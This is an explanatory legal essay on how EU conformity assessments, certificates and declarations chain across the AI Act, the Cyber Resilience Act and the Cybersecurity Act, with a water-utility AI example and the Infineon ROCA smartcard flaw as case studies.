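# How chained certification schemes can turn weak AI assurance into strong legal status

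## How a private assessment gains legal force

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a toy, a lift or a pacemaker usually shows that the product meets the relevant law, alone or with an outside assessor it pays, instead of applying to a ministry for permission. The company then marks the product with the letters "CE" and can sell it in every member state.

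An assessment result can also count under a law other than the one that prompted it. This is called a transfer, and two or more transfers in a row, each relying on the one before, form a chain. Chains matter for artificial intelligence because the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, relies heavily on other product laws. For example, a cybersecurity declaration can establish compliance with part of the Act, and bodies that assess medical devices can gain the power to assess AI. Each step may be sensible on its own, but the worry is that a weak assessment at the start of a chain can lead to a strong legal status that few people can question.

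### From requirement to market

Most EU product laws share a template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. It has two main parts, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain. Regulation 765/2008 organises the private assessors and the public bodies that supervise them. Decision 768/2008 is a pattern for drafting individual laws, with ready-made definitions, duties and assessment procedures. (All four writers work at Germany's accreditation body, so this is a view from inside the system, and a fairly critical one.)

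One example is a hypothetical surgical suture in Class III, the class for the most critical medical devices under Directive 93/42. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 has since replaced the directive but keeps the same general plan. Sharpston (2013), an Advocate General's opinion in *Laboratoires Lyocentre*, is a good guide to the directive. Advocates General advise the EU's Court of Justice, but their opinions do not bind it.

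The legislator writes "essential requirements", which describe results, such as safety in the intended use, and leave the engineering open. They are too general to test a product against, so private organisations write technical standards that supply the detail. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) traces the route a standard takes. The European Commission sends a request listing the legal provisions that the standard should support. Committees at two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text through national delegations. An annex maps the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine the mapping. National standards bodies then vote. The text becomes a harmonised standard, with legal effect, only once the EU's Official Journal has published its reference.

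Nobody signs a standard the way a manufacturer signs a declaration, and much of the cost of writing standards falls on organisations that can spare experts for the committees. In AI, these are mostly large international companies, while civil society groups often have only observer status, according to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer may prove compliance without following the standard, but few do because it costs more and the outcome is less certain. The European Union intended to encourage the use of standards, and a recital of Decision 768/2008 presents the legal advantage of following them as a way to do this.

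The next step is the assessment, and who carries it out depends on the risk. Decision 768/2008 offers eight procedures, lettered A to H, from which each product law picks (the medical device laws have their own versions). Internal control is at the light end, and the provider does the assessment alone. Makers of low-risk (Class I) medical devices use it, as do providers of most high-risk AI systems. A Class III suture must be assessed by a notified body, which is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to assess products under a given law. The manufacturer signs a contract with the notified body and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on the same arrangement.

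The suture's maker can choose whether the notified body audits the company's full quality assurance system or examines a specimen of the product and checks production. The audit mainly shows how the company works, while the examination shows what one specimen was like on the day. Either route can lead to the certificate required to sell a Class III device.

The manufacturer itself signs the final document, the declaration of conformity, in which it states that the suture meets the law and takes responsibility for that statement. It then applies the CE marking. No public official need have looked at the suture up to this point. When the European Commission (2012) proposed new device rules, it acknowledged that regulators did not authorise medical devices before sale, and that the marking let the devices circulate in the EU, the EFTA countries and Turkey.

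Businesses further down the supply chain mostly check documents. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled that dealers need not make sure that CE-marked goods meet the safety requirements (reported in Healthcare in Europe, *Dealers are not responsible for faulty CE marked products*, 2006). Under the Court's *Dürr Dental* judgment of June 2026, distributors of medical devices must check that the CE marking and the declaration of conformity are coherent (summarised in Simmons & Simmons, *CJEU clarifies MDR distributor due diligence*, 2026). This check will catch a declaration for the wrong product, but not a defect in the product itself, such as a weak thread.

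The last step is market surveillance. Publicly funded national authorities investigate products already on sale and can order them off the market. They are the first people in the sequence who examine the suture itself and do not make it, sell it or take a fee from its maker.

### Who assesses the assessors

A system that lets companies pick and pay their own assessors needs some assurance about the assessors. This assurance comes in two forms that people often confuse.

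In accreditation, a national accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent to perform a specific task. Each member state has one such body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority that assesses the private assessors and continues to monitor them. Designation is an act of the state that gives an assessor the legal power to issue certificates that count under a particular law. The state notifies the Commission and the other member states of its choice, which is why a designated assessor is called a "notified body". Accreditation often supports a designation, though EU law does not always require it.

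Accreditation and designation are both specific to a field. Accreditation for testing the strength of thread is not evidence of skill with software, and designation under one law gives no power under another unless another rule extends it. The AI Act contains such rules, so the scope of an assessor's original approval matters a good deal.

The accreditation body examines the notified body, the notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and perhaps a specimen, and the manufacturer examines the sutures. There is real public supervision here, but most of it is of organisations. A surgeon who opens a packet relies on three or four judgements, of which only one or two were about sutures.

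### Presumed and deemed

Two legal devices turn these private judgements into legal status.

A presumption of conformity is a legal rule that treats a requirement as met, unless shown otherwise, on the basis of something else, such as a certificate or compliance with a standard. The suture benefits from two such presumptions. If its maker has followed the harmonised standards, member states must presume that it meets the essential requirements. Once it bears the CE marking, they must presume that it complies with the whole directive and let it circulate. Sharpston notes that the second presumption can also be rebutted in certain circumstances.

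The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. The manufacturer still has to comply, as Bisconti and Galisai stress, but it can cite the standard instead of defending its own method in detail, and anyone who doubts the product has to produce the evidence. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Berendt and colleagues describe the AI Act's version as applying "if and to the extent that" a company adheres to the harmonised standards. If a standard covers half of a requirement, the provider has to prove compliance with the other half in the ordinary way.

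An authority could challenge the suture under the safeguard clause of Directive 93/42. If a member state found that a device might endanger patients even when used correctly, it had to withdraw or restrict the device, tell the Commission at once and give its reasons. The clause listed three causes of non-compliance, each of which corresponds to a way of challenging a presumption of conformity: the device fails the essential requirements regardless of the standard, the maker applied the standard incorrectly, or the standard itself is defective. The Commission then decided whether the state's measures were justified. A separate article covered markings that a manufacturer should not have applied. The manufacturer had to correct the problem, and if it did not, the state had to restrict the product or take it off the market.

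Deemed compliance differs from a presumption of compliance. It counts a requirement as met once stated conditions are fulfilled, and how far anyone can rebut it depends on those conditions. For example, a law might require sterile sutures, and the plant that sterilises them might hold a certificate. If the certificate creates a presumption, an inspector who finds bacteria in a sealed packet has strong evidence to rebut it. If the law instead deems the sutures sterile whenever the plant holds a valid certificate, finding bacteria does not change their legal status. The inspector has to show that a condition failed, such as that the certificate had lapsed or covered a different plant, or use another power, such as a general power to remove dangerous goods.

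If the imaginary law also required the maker to demonstrate that the finished suture is sterile, the inspector could again argue about bacteria, and the deeming rule would work much like a presumption. The legal effect of "deemed to comply" therefore depends largely on the wording that follows it.

### The hospital that did not want the sutures

A dispute over sutures showed how strong the status is in practice. In 2003 the Venizeleio-Pananeio public hospital in Heraklion, Crete, called for tenders for medical devices. One bidder offered sutures with the CE marking, but the hospital decided that they were unsuitable for the planned use, as Agence Europe's *EC marking protects products from summary exclusion from tendering procedures* (2006) reported. The case went to the European Court of Justice, and the report's headline summarises Advocate General Sharpston's advice. The court gave its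 judgment on 14 June 2007 in *Medipac-Kazantzidis AE v Venizeleio-Pananeio (PE.S.Y. KRITIS)* (2007).

Under *Medipac*, a hospital that doubts the safety of a CE-marked device cannot reject it on its own judgment. It has to take its concern to the national authority, which can use the directive's procedures. The presumption remains rebuttable, a point for which Sharpston later cited *Medipac*, but only through those procedures. The trade journal Clinica stated the limit on hospital buyers more bluntly in its headline, *Purchasers have "no right to make judgements" on CE marking*. According to Agence Europe (2009), the Court found in March 2009 that Greece had breached EU procurement law because its hospitals had rejected CE-marked devices without following the directive's procedures.

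If every hospital could overrule the marking, a manufacturer would in effect face thousands of regulators, and a buyer who preferred a local supplier could use a safety concern as a pretext. The rule instead sends doubts to an authority whose decision covers the whole country and which must give the Commission its reasons. This can look perverse, since the people who will use a suture are well placed to judge it. It is also slower, and it depends on the authority acting.

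States face the same limit. According to the UN Environment Programme's summary of *Nordiska Dental* (2009), the Court held that a member state could not ban the commercial export of CE-marked dental amalgam for containing mercury.

A CE marking is strong evidence within the law that created it, but it does not decide whether that law applies to a product. The *Lyocentre* case concerned this limit. Gynocaps, a capsule of live bacteria, was on sale in Finland and at least four other EU countries as a CE-marked medical device. In 2008 the Finnish medicines agency decided that it worked pharmacologically and metabolically, which made it a medicine in need of a marketing authorisation. Sharpston thought that neither the marking nor the other countries' classification prevented Finland from reaching that conclusion. Otherwise the first authority to classify a product would in effect decide for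 everyone. On her reading, a reclassified product had to leave the market immediately.

### Why accept someone else's result

The main reason to let an assessment result count under a second law is to avoid doing the same work twice. An AI system inside a medical device falls under both device law and AI law, and without some form of transfer its maker might need two assessments, with overlapping files and two sets of fees. Testing the same sample again by the same method would usually give the same answer. Jacobs and colleagues trace the aim of avoiding this duplication to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which proposed to fold AI checks into existing assessment mechanisms.

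Assessors are also scarce. In 2012, by the Commission's count, around 80 notified bodies served the whole European market for medium- and high-risk medical devices. When one of them repeats another's work, it has less time for products nobody has examined. Bisconti and Galisai add a cost argument that applies more strongly to AI than to thread, because developers update models often and a full re-evaluation after each update could be prohibitively expensive.

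A transfer can improve the assessment. The danger of a diagnostic algorithm often lies in how doctors respond to its output, and an assessor with years of experience in clinical equipment may understand that better than an AI specialist. Jacobs and colleagues accept the aim of avoiding duplication but doubt the result, because procedures designed for other products may not suit risks specific to AI. Their objection concerns how well the assessment matches the requirement, which one can check case by case.

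### Four questions for any transfer

The scope gap is the part of the later requirement that the first assessment did not examine. Such gaps can arise without anyone being careless. Bisconti and Galisai warn that where sector authorities and digital authorities both oversee a product, each may assume that the other is responsible for a given control. A certificate's title is a poor guide to what was covered, so finding a gap requires a clause-by-clause comparison of what the assessor examined with what the second law requires.

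Evidence is outdated if it was sound when gathered but no longer describes the product or the threats it faces. A suture in 2026 can be the same as it was in 2020, but an AI model probably isn't the same after several updates and a change in the data it receives. Bisconti and Galisai therefore regard a single evaluation at launch as insufficient. Security evidence can become outdated even when the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

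Several certificates can rest on one laboratory report. They are then not independent evidence, and they make a file look better supported than it is. Suppose a laboratory overlooks one serious flaw in ten. A second laboratory working separately would probably catch some of the flaws the first one missed, but a second certificate based on the first laboratory's report would not reveal any of them.

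If an assessor suspends a certificate, or someone finds it to be wrong, the legal statuses that rest on it ought to end or at least come up for review. A withdrawal failure occurs when those statuses remain. Even the original certificate can be hard to suspend. The law firm CMS (2024) describes how Norway's notified body suspended the certificate of a medical device in use across Europe. The manufacturer, which was CMS's client, obtained an injunction against the suspension while its appeal was pending, and then won the appeal. National procedure determines whether a court can review such a decision at all. Anyone relying on that certificate under a second law would have needed to learn of the suspension, the injunction and the appeal in turn.

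## From a cybersecurity declaration to compliance with the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust against errors and faults, and secure against deliberate attacks. A provider can meet the security requirement, set out in Article 15(5), directly by testing its system against such attacks and documenting the results. EU law also lets it reuse evidence produced under two cybersecurity laws. The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, sets up a framework for voluntary certificates. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", a category that covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network.

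### Certificates and declarations

The older route uses a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42(2), in the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* page, a high-risk system that has either document is "presumed to comply" with the security requirements of Article 15 "in so far as" the document covers them.

How much a certificate covers depends on who drafts its scope. Under the EUCC, the EU scheme based on the international Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against a "security target", a document that lists the product's security claims. The applicant may define the target itself, according to the copy of the EUCC regulation on Glama. A separate "AVA_VAN level", defined in the official text on EUR-Lex (2025), measures how much work went into judging whether attackers could exploit the product's weaknesses.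 Levels 1 and 2 correspond to a "substantial" certificate, and levels 3 to 5 to a "high" one. A "high" certificate is therefore strong evidence about the claims in the target but no evidence about anything the applicant left out. For example, if the target contains no claim about training data, even a "high" certificate does not cover poisoned training data.

The newer route relies on a declaration. Under Article 42(3), added by the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system is "deemed to comply" with the security requirements of Article 15 if it falls within the scope of the CRA and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The paragraph has no "in so far as", and "deemed" sounds firmer than "presumed", but as with the imaginary rule about sterile sutures, the conditions matter more than the verb. The European Parliament and Council's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) sets three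 conditions. The product has to fulfil Part I of the CRA's Annex I, on its security properties; the manufacturer's processes have to comply with Part II, on handling vulnerabilities; and the CRA declaration of conformity has to demonstrate that the product achieves "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act.

That last condition is odd because it repeats the AI Act requirement that the rule was supposed to settle. A declaration of conformity is also a short form, with the product's name, the manufacturer's address, a statement of compliance, a list of standards or certificates and a signature. It can assert that a product resists attack, but it can't demonstrate this in an engineer's sense. On a lenient reading, the assertion is enough, while on a strict one the manufacturer also needs evidence for it in its technical file. The strict reading fits the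 word "demonstrated" better. It also gives the condition a practical effect, since any manufacturer that wants the benefit will make the assertion. The CRA's main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, so the courts have had little occasion to choose between the two readings.

Article 12(1) has no "in so far as" either, but the phrase appears in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of each law. It is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, recital 51 of the CRA, and recital 19 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to recital 19, Article 42(3) is meant to make the CRA rule more visible, and the two laws should interact as before. The best reading is probably that a declaration covering part of the security requirement settles only that part. But recitals guide interpretation and cannot override the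 articles, and a provider who reads only Article 42(3) will see "deemed" without that limit.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024), a certified product is also presumed to meet Annex I of the CRA, again only "in so far as" the certificate covers the requirements. The Commission specifies which schemes qualify through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and Recital 82 names the EUCC as one to specify. A certificate at level "substantial" or above also exempts the manufacturer from any third-party assessment of the same requirements that the CRA would otherwise impose.

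Put together, Article 27 and Article 12 make a chain. An EUCC certificate creates a presumption that the product meets the CRA, and meeting the CRA is a condition for deemed compliance with the AI Act. The legal verb gets stronger along the way, from "presumed" to "deemed", although nobody has examined anything new. Used directly under Article 42(2), the same certificate would support only a presumption limited to what it covers. Used through the CRA, it supports a declaration, and the manufacturer writes the declaration. (Neither law spells out whether presumed fulfilment of Annex I counts as fulfilment for the purposes of Article 12. It probably does until someone rebuts it, because otherwise the presumption would lose much of its use.)

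In the summer of 2026 the first link in this chain, the EUCC delegated act, was still missing. The timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page scheduled it for the last quarter of the year. In June the Commission was refining the conditions and planned to circulate a paper on the act's contents before drafting it, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). According to the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, an EUCC certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the CRA until the act applies.

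### Software for a water network

Suppose a company sells software to water utilities. The software uses a neural network to monitor pressure and flow sensors across the pipes. When the readings look like a burst main, it closes valves without waiting for an operator, because a sudden loss of pressure can draw dirty water into the supply.

This is a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the AI Act, its list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in the supply of water, and one of the Act's recitals gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. But the 2026 amendments narrowed the category. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 7 that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. If the company sold the same neural network only to cut the pumps' electricity bill, that would be performance optimisation,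 and Article 15 would not apply. The provider decides the intended purpose, so it has some room in how it describes the product.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance that the Commission published in July, explains that the CRA covers software only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it. If the utility only logs in to a program on the vendor's servers, the CRA usually does not apply and the declaration route is unavailable. If the utility installs a program that relies on a model on the vendor's servers, the remote part counts as part of the product. Software on the market before 11 December 2027 comes under the CRA's product requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, and utilities tend to keep their control systems for a long time.

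If the utility installs the software in 2028, two laws will require a conformity assessment of its cybersecurity. CRA Article 12(2) resolves the overlap in favour of the AI Act's procedure. For safety components in critical infrastructure, Article 43(2) of the AI Act prescribes internal control, which means that the company assesses its own product.

Article 12(3) has an exception for products on the CRA's lists of "important" and "critical" products. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system, and the AI Act would let the provider assess it alone, the CRA's own procedures apply to the cybersecurity part of the assessment. Recital 51 explains that giving priority to the AI Act's procedure should not lower the level of assurance for these products. The legislators saw that a company might replace a demanding assessment with an easy one, and wrote the exception to prevent this.

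The exception does not cover the water software. A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features it needs for its intended purpose. The lists include password managers, routers, smart door locks, firewalls and smartcards. They also include "network management systems", but this refers to computer networks. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the CRA listed industrial control systems for essential services, such as water supply, but the final law dropped them. The water software therefore falls into the default category, and the Commission's draft guidance confirms that makers of default products can always use internal control.

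The result is that nobody outside the company has to examine the software's cybersecurity before it goes on sale.

If the company builds a firewall into the software, the software stays in the default category because its core functionality is still water control. Under the draft guidance, a router with a built-in firewall likewise remains a router. If the company sells the firewall as a separate module, the module is a product of its own and needs an outside assessment. Even for products in the lower "important" class, the maker can use internal control if it applies a harmonised standard that covers the core functionality. One of the Commission's examples is an antivirus program that also includes a disk cleaner and a tool against web tracking. The maker can assess the whole program itself by applying a standard that covers only the antivirus part, but it must document how it handles the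 risks of the other two features and gets no presumption of conformity for them. A company that misdescribes its product to reach an easier procedure risks a fine.

The transfer is responsible for little of this in the example. Without Article 42(3), the AI Act would still let the company assess the water software by internal control, without outside review. But the transfer does change the content of the company's file, because the company can answer Annex I of the CRA and sign a declaration instead of answering Article 15(5) attack by attack.

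The buyer may be able to ask for more. Under the *Medipac* judgment, a Greek hospital could not reject CE-marked sutures on its own assessment, and the CRA likewise bars member states from adding requirements for market access. But at the June meeting the European Commission noted that member states may require higher levels of security for specific uses, including public procurement, through voluntary labelling. A state that wanted independent tests of the software in its water supply could therefore try to require them through its purchasing rules.

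### Attacks on a model and Annex I

Article 15(5) and Annex I are awkward to compare because they are structured differently. Article 15(5) names kinds of attack on AI systems and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. Part I of Annex I mostly names properties that any secure product should have, such as access control and encryption, and Part II lists duties for handling vulnerabilities. The table pairs each attack with the closest specific requirement in Annex I.

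| Attack in Article 15(5) | Closest specific requirement in CRA Annex I | What the requirement may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: someone tampers with the training data | Protect the integrity of data that the product stores, sends or processes | Tampering before the product existed |
| Model poisoning: someone tampers with a pre-trained component | Document components and fix their vulnerabilities | Hidden behaviour that nobody has reported |
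| Adversarial examples: someone designs inputs that make the model err | Limit the attack surface; ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Harmful inputs through a legitimate channel |
| Confidentiality attacks: someone extracts private information from the system | Protect the confidentiality of data, for instance by encryption | Leaks through the model's ordinary answers |

The water company trains its neural network on ten years of sensor records from several utilities. In a data poisoning attack, someone gets into one of the archives and relabels a certain kind of burst as normal night-time demand. The finished software can then encrypt every record and authenticate every user, yet still leave the valves open during that kind of burst. The integrity requirement in Annex I concerns manipulation "not authorised by the user", wording that suits a product in use but fits a training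 archive poorly. The requirement fits better if the software keeps learning from the utility's own data after installation.

The company could be exposed to model poisoning if it starts from a downloaded pre-trained model. The CRA requires due diligence on third-party components, but in Article 13(5) rather than Annex I. Annex I requires a list of components, known as a software bill of materials, but the European Commission told the expert group in June that under the CRA these lists serve only to handle vulnerabilities. They work well when someone publishes a flaw in a named software library, but a backdoor hidden in a model's weights may never get a published entry that the company could look up.

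Adversarial examples are the hardest case. An attacker who controls two pressure sensors could send slightly altered readings that make the neural network miss a burst. The readings arrive through the right channel and in the right format, so a check on access would find nothing wrong. This is arguably a "known exploitable vulnerability", because the CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But nearly every neural network has some weakness of this kind, so on a literal reading almost none could go on sale. The CRA limits "exploitable" to what an adversary could use under practical operating conditions, so the answer depends on how practical the attack is, which the manufacturer judges under internal control.

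Confidentiality attacks are the closest match, since both laws have the same aim. Encryption does not stop an attacker from querying the model thousands of times and inferring its training data from the answers. But Annex I also mentions "other technical means", which could include a limit on the number of queries. Article 15(5) ends its list with "model flaws", a term so broad that the CRA's duties to find and repair vulnerabilities probably cover part of it.

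Annex I of the CRA, in turn, requires secure default settings, security updates and a policy for people who report flaws, none of which Article 15(5) spells out. Manufacturers must also test a product regularly and, in most cases, support it for at least five years. Orrick notes that repeating the same test unchanged is not enough. An attacker trying to disrupt a water supply will probably try the default password before designing adversarial sensor readings. The CRA may well be the more demanding law for ordinary attacks, and a provider that takes Annex I seriously will have a product that is safer against them than one that writes a few paragraphs about Article 15(5).

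The transfer is also limited to cybersecurity, because Article 12(1) leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements in place. The CRA declaration does not cover the case where the neural network misreads the pressure on a freezing night with no attacker involved. The boundary between security and robustness is blurred for adversarial examples, which researchers commonly treat as a robustness problem. This overlap helps, because a provider that tests properly for robustness will find some of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

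### What the recitals add

Recital 77 of the AI Act is meant to address this scope gap. It says a manufacturer assessing the cybersecurity risks of a high-risk AI system under the CRA should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's behaviour, "including AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recital 51 of the CRA has nearly the same wording. Neither recital mentions model poisoning or confidentiality attacks, although "such as" leaves the list open.

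A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one connects to a provision that does. The first point of Annex I requires manufacturers to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The European Commission treated this as a catch-all in its draft guidance. If the risk assessment identifies a risk that the specific requirements do not fully address, the manufacturer has to take further measures against it. So once the water company lists "poisoned training data" in its risk assessment, it has to address that risk, perhaps by checking where the records came from or by comparing archives. It cannot dismiss the risk because the checks are expensive, since under the draft guidance a manufacturer's risk tolerance and costs are irrelevant to whether it has met the requirements.

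If the company never considers poisoning, it should still fail the third condition of Article 12(1), at least on the strict reading. Its declaration would not demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so deemed compliance would not apply.

The law mostly closes the scope gap, but in practice much depends on the risk assessment. For the water software, no one outside the company that wrote the assessment has to read it before sale. An engineer who knows industrial security but not machine learning could leave out data poisoning in good faith, and the declaration would look the same as one from a company that had spent months on the problem.

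A detailed standard could help such an engineer, but the CRA standards are at an early stage. The Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the telecommunications standards institute, for them in February 2025. In *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for its share. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles, with over 30 standards in development. Each standard must still be cited in the Official Journal before it has legal effect. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reports a draft amendment that would give the standards bodies until the end of December 2026 to deliver the product-specific standards.

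Those product-specific standards cover only the important and critical products, so none applies to the water software. The Commission told the expert group in June that it was preparing a second request for standards, to cover products outside the two lists. It is unclear whether any of the resulting standards will address poisoned data. Separate harmonised standards are being prepared for the AI Act.

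Official guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together may come sooner. Members of the expert group and the EU's AI Board held a first joint meeting in November 2025 and a second on 20 May 2026, where they discussed draft questions and answers. According to the June minutes, the guidance is to cover how the security requirements relate, which assessment approach to use and how to report incidents. The European Commission tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026. The guidance would not bind the courts, but it could specify what a declaration must contain to "demonstrate" the Article 15 level, and whether a manufacturer has to address each attack in Article 15(5) individually.

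### After the sale

Market surveillance is the main answer to the objection that nobody outside the company checks. For products that are high-risk AI systems, the CRA assigns surveillance to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, in cooperation with the cybersecurity authorities. This reduces the risk, which Bisconti and Galisai raised, that each authority will leave a problem to the other. Germany's cybersecurity agency also chairs a working group of the national CRA authorities, which was due to meet in Berlin in late June 2026.

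These authorities have a fairly strong legal position. Article 12(1) requires the product to actually fulfil Annex I, so a valid document is not enough. If an authority shows that the water software has an unaddressed weakness to poisoned data, it can conclude that the company has not met the conditions, and the product is then no longer deemed compliant.

But the authority has to pick this product out of a very large market and then know how to examine a neural network. Incident reports should help it choose. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Data poisoning is harder to recognise as a security incident than a hacked password, however. If poisoned data makes a neural network miss a burst main, the failure looks much like an ordinary mistake,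 and the manufacturer may never find out that it has something to report.

The evidence can also go out of date. Under the draft guidance, a software update makes a product count as new, and so require a new assessment, if the update changes the product's intended purpose or introduces risks that the original assessment did not foresee. If the water company planned from the start to retrain its neural network every three months, and included this in its risk assessment, a retrained version would probably not count as new. The old declaration, signed before the retrained model existed, would then still cover it. The company must still keep the risk assessment up to date, but again no outsider has to check that it does.

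The European Commission told the expert group that security specialists had significant concerns about advanced AI models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

### When a certificate is withdrawn

Certificates may come to play a larger part. In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act with a new regulation, COM(2026) 11. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes the rollout of the existing certification framework as "stalled". The proposal aims to speed up the development of schemes and promote certification as a "compliance tool", including a new kind of certificate for the security of whole organisations. Certification would stay voluntary. The case for using it this way is again that it would reduce duplicate work when assessors are scarce. The proposal would also repeal Regulation 2019/881,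 which both Article 42(2) of the AI Act and Article 27 of the CRA cite by number, so the transfers in those articles would need to carry over to the new framework.

Each certificate used in this way adds to the legal statuses that depend on certification. Suppose the EUCC delegated act is in force and the water company obtains a certificate at the "substantial" level for the login and encryption functions of its software. It cites the certificate in its CRA declaration and treats the security part of Article 15 as met. A year later somebody finds a serious flaw in the login function, and the certification body withdraws the certificate.

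According to the minutes of the CRA expert group's June meeting, some participants raised questions about the EUCC and the CRA, "including the consequences of an EUCC certificate being withdrawn", but the minutes record no answer.

Articles 12 and 27 only partly settle what happens when a certificate is withdrawn. Article 27 attaches the presumption to a product for which a certificate "has been issued". Read literally, that includes a certificate that was later withdrawn, though it would be perverse to let such a certificate support a presumption. If the presumption ends, the software does not automatically break the law. The company can repair the login function and prove compliance in another way. Until it does, its status under the AI Act rests on a declaration that cites a withdrawn certificate. The company has a duty to keep its documentation accurate, so it ought to act. But neither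 article requires the certification body to tell the authority that enforces the AI Act, or the utility running the software, about the withdrawal.

The water company can manage this problem because it was always entitled to assess its own product. A firewall maker would be in a worse position. Firewalls need a third-party assessment, and under Article 27 a certificate can take its place. Once the certificate is gone, the firewall has had no valid third-party assessment. The delegated act could settle whether the maker must stop selling until a notified body has examined the product, how long the maker has to arrange this, and what happens to firewalls already installed. A flaw in a widely used certified component, as has already occurred in security chips, would put many manufacturers in that position at once, all looking for a notified body in the same few weeks.

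## Infineon chips: one flaw behind many security certificates

The best-documented flaws in a widely used certified component come from Infineon, a German company and one of the largest makers of security chips. Its chips hold secret keys inside passports, identity cards, laptops and login tokens. Many are certified under the Common Criteria, the standard behind the EUCC. In 2017 researchers published ROCA, a flaw in the code that generated keys on these chips, and in 2024 another researcher published EUCLEAK, a flaw in the code that made signatures. Both flaws had gone undetected in demanding evaluations and had spread into products that other companies made and other laboratories evaluated.

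### A certified card on a certified chip

A smartcard has at least two layers: a chip, often with a library of cryptographic functions from the chip's maker, and above it an operating system with applications, often from a different company. In a composite evaluation, one laboratory evaluates the chip and a certification body certifies it. A second laboratory then evaluates the finished card, taking the chip's results as given and examining the new layer and how it uses the chip. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) explains why this appeals to the card's maker, which has to prove only that it uses the certified part correctly, not that the part is secure.

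Most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and dozens of different cards can use the same chip, so reusing the chip's evaluation can save a lot of money.

The second laboratory still has to check how a product uses a certified component, and it can get this wrong. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified card called Athena IDProtect, which used a certified library from the chip maker Atmel. The library offered a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its public documents stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The card probably called the fast set by mistake, and its signing times leaked information about its keys. The library's certificate was accurate, and the scope gap lay in how the card used the library.

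The German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite every 18 months to keep the evidence about the chip current.

### From a chip to a handwritten signature

Electronic signatures give this chain legal effect. They also involve digital certificates. Unlike a security certificate, which is a verdict on a product, a digital certificate is a file that ties a cryptographic key to a named person.

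CardOS V5.3 QES, a signature card from Atos, shows the whole sequence. In September 2012 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, certified an Infineon chip with its library for RSA, a widely used signature method. On 6 August 2014 it certified the card, which it describes as built on that chip, after an evaluation by the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik. Two days later A-SIT, the Austrian body that approves signature devices, approved the card as a "secure signature-creation device". A person with such a card and a suitable ("qualified") digital certificate could then sign a contract from a computer.

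The approval, A-SIT's *Bescheinigung nach § 18 Abs. 5 SigG* (2014), is five pages long and refers to the German certification report for the tests. It is signed electronically, with a note that Austrian law in principle treats the document like one signed by hand. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which replaced the directive behind the Austrian law, gives qualified electronic signatures the same effect in every member state.

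Austrian law required that nobody could derive the secret signing key. It also treated the security requirements as met if a device matched recognised standards listed by the European Commission. Anyone who could derive the key could probably have shown easily that the card did not match the standard, but somebody had to find the weakness first. Nobody after the chip's own laboratory was obliged to examine how the chip generated keys. When A-SIT approved the card again in June 2016, it still cited the 2012 chip certificate.

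### Predictable primes

An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers. The card publishes their product but not the primes, and the method is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from the product. Finding large primes by trial and error is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a faster method called "Fast Prime", which built each candidate from a formula with a few random numbers.

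In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (October 2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues found that the library's formula gave a 256-bit prime only 99 bits of randomness. They worked out the formula without seeing the library's code, using statistical patterns in keys that Infineon cards had generated. They then adapted a known method that recovers a whole prime once an attacker knows enough of its bits. An attacker could do this with only the public key, without physical access to the card. A test that takes microseconds could also show whether a public key came from the flawed library.

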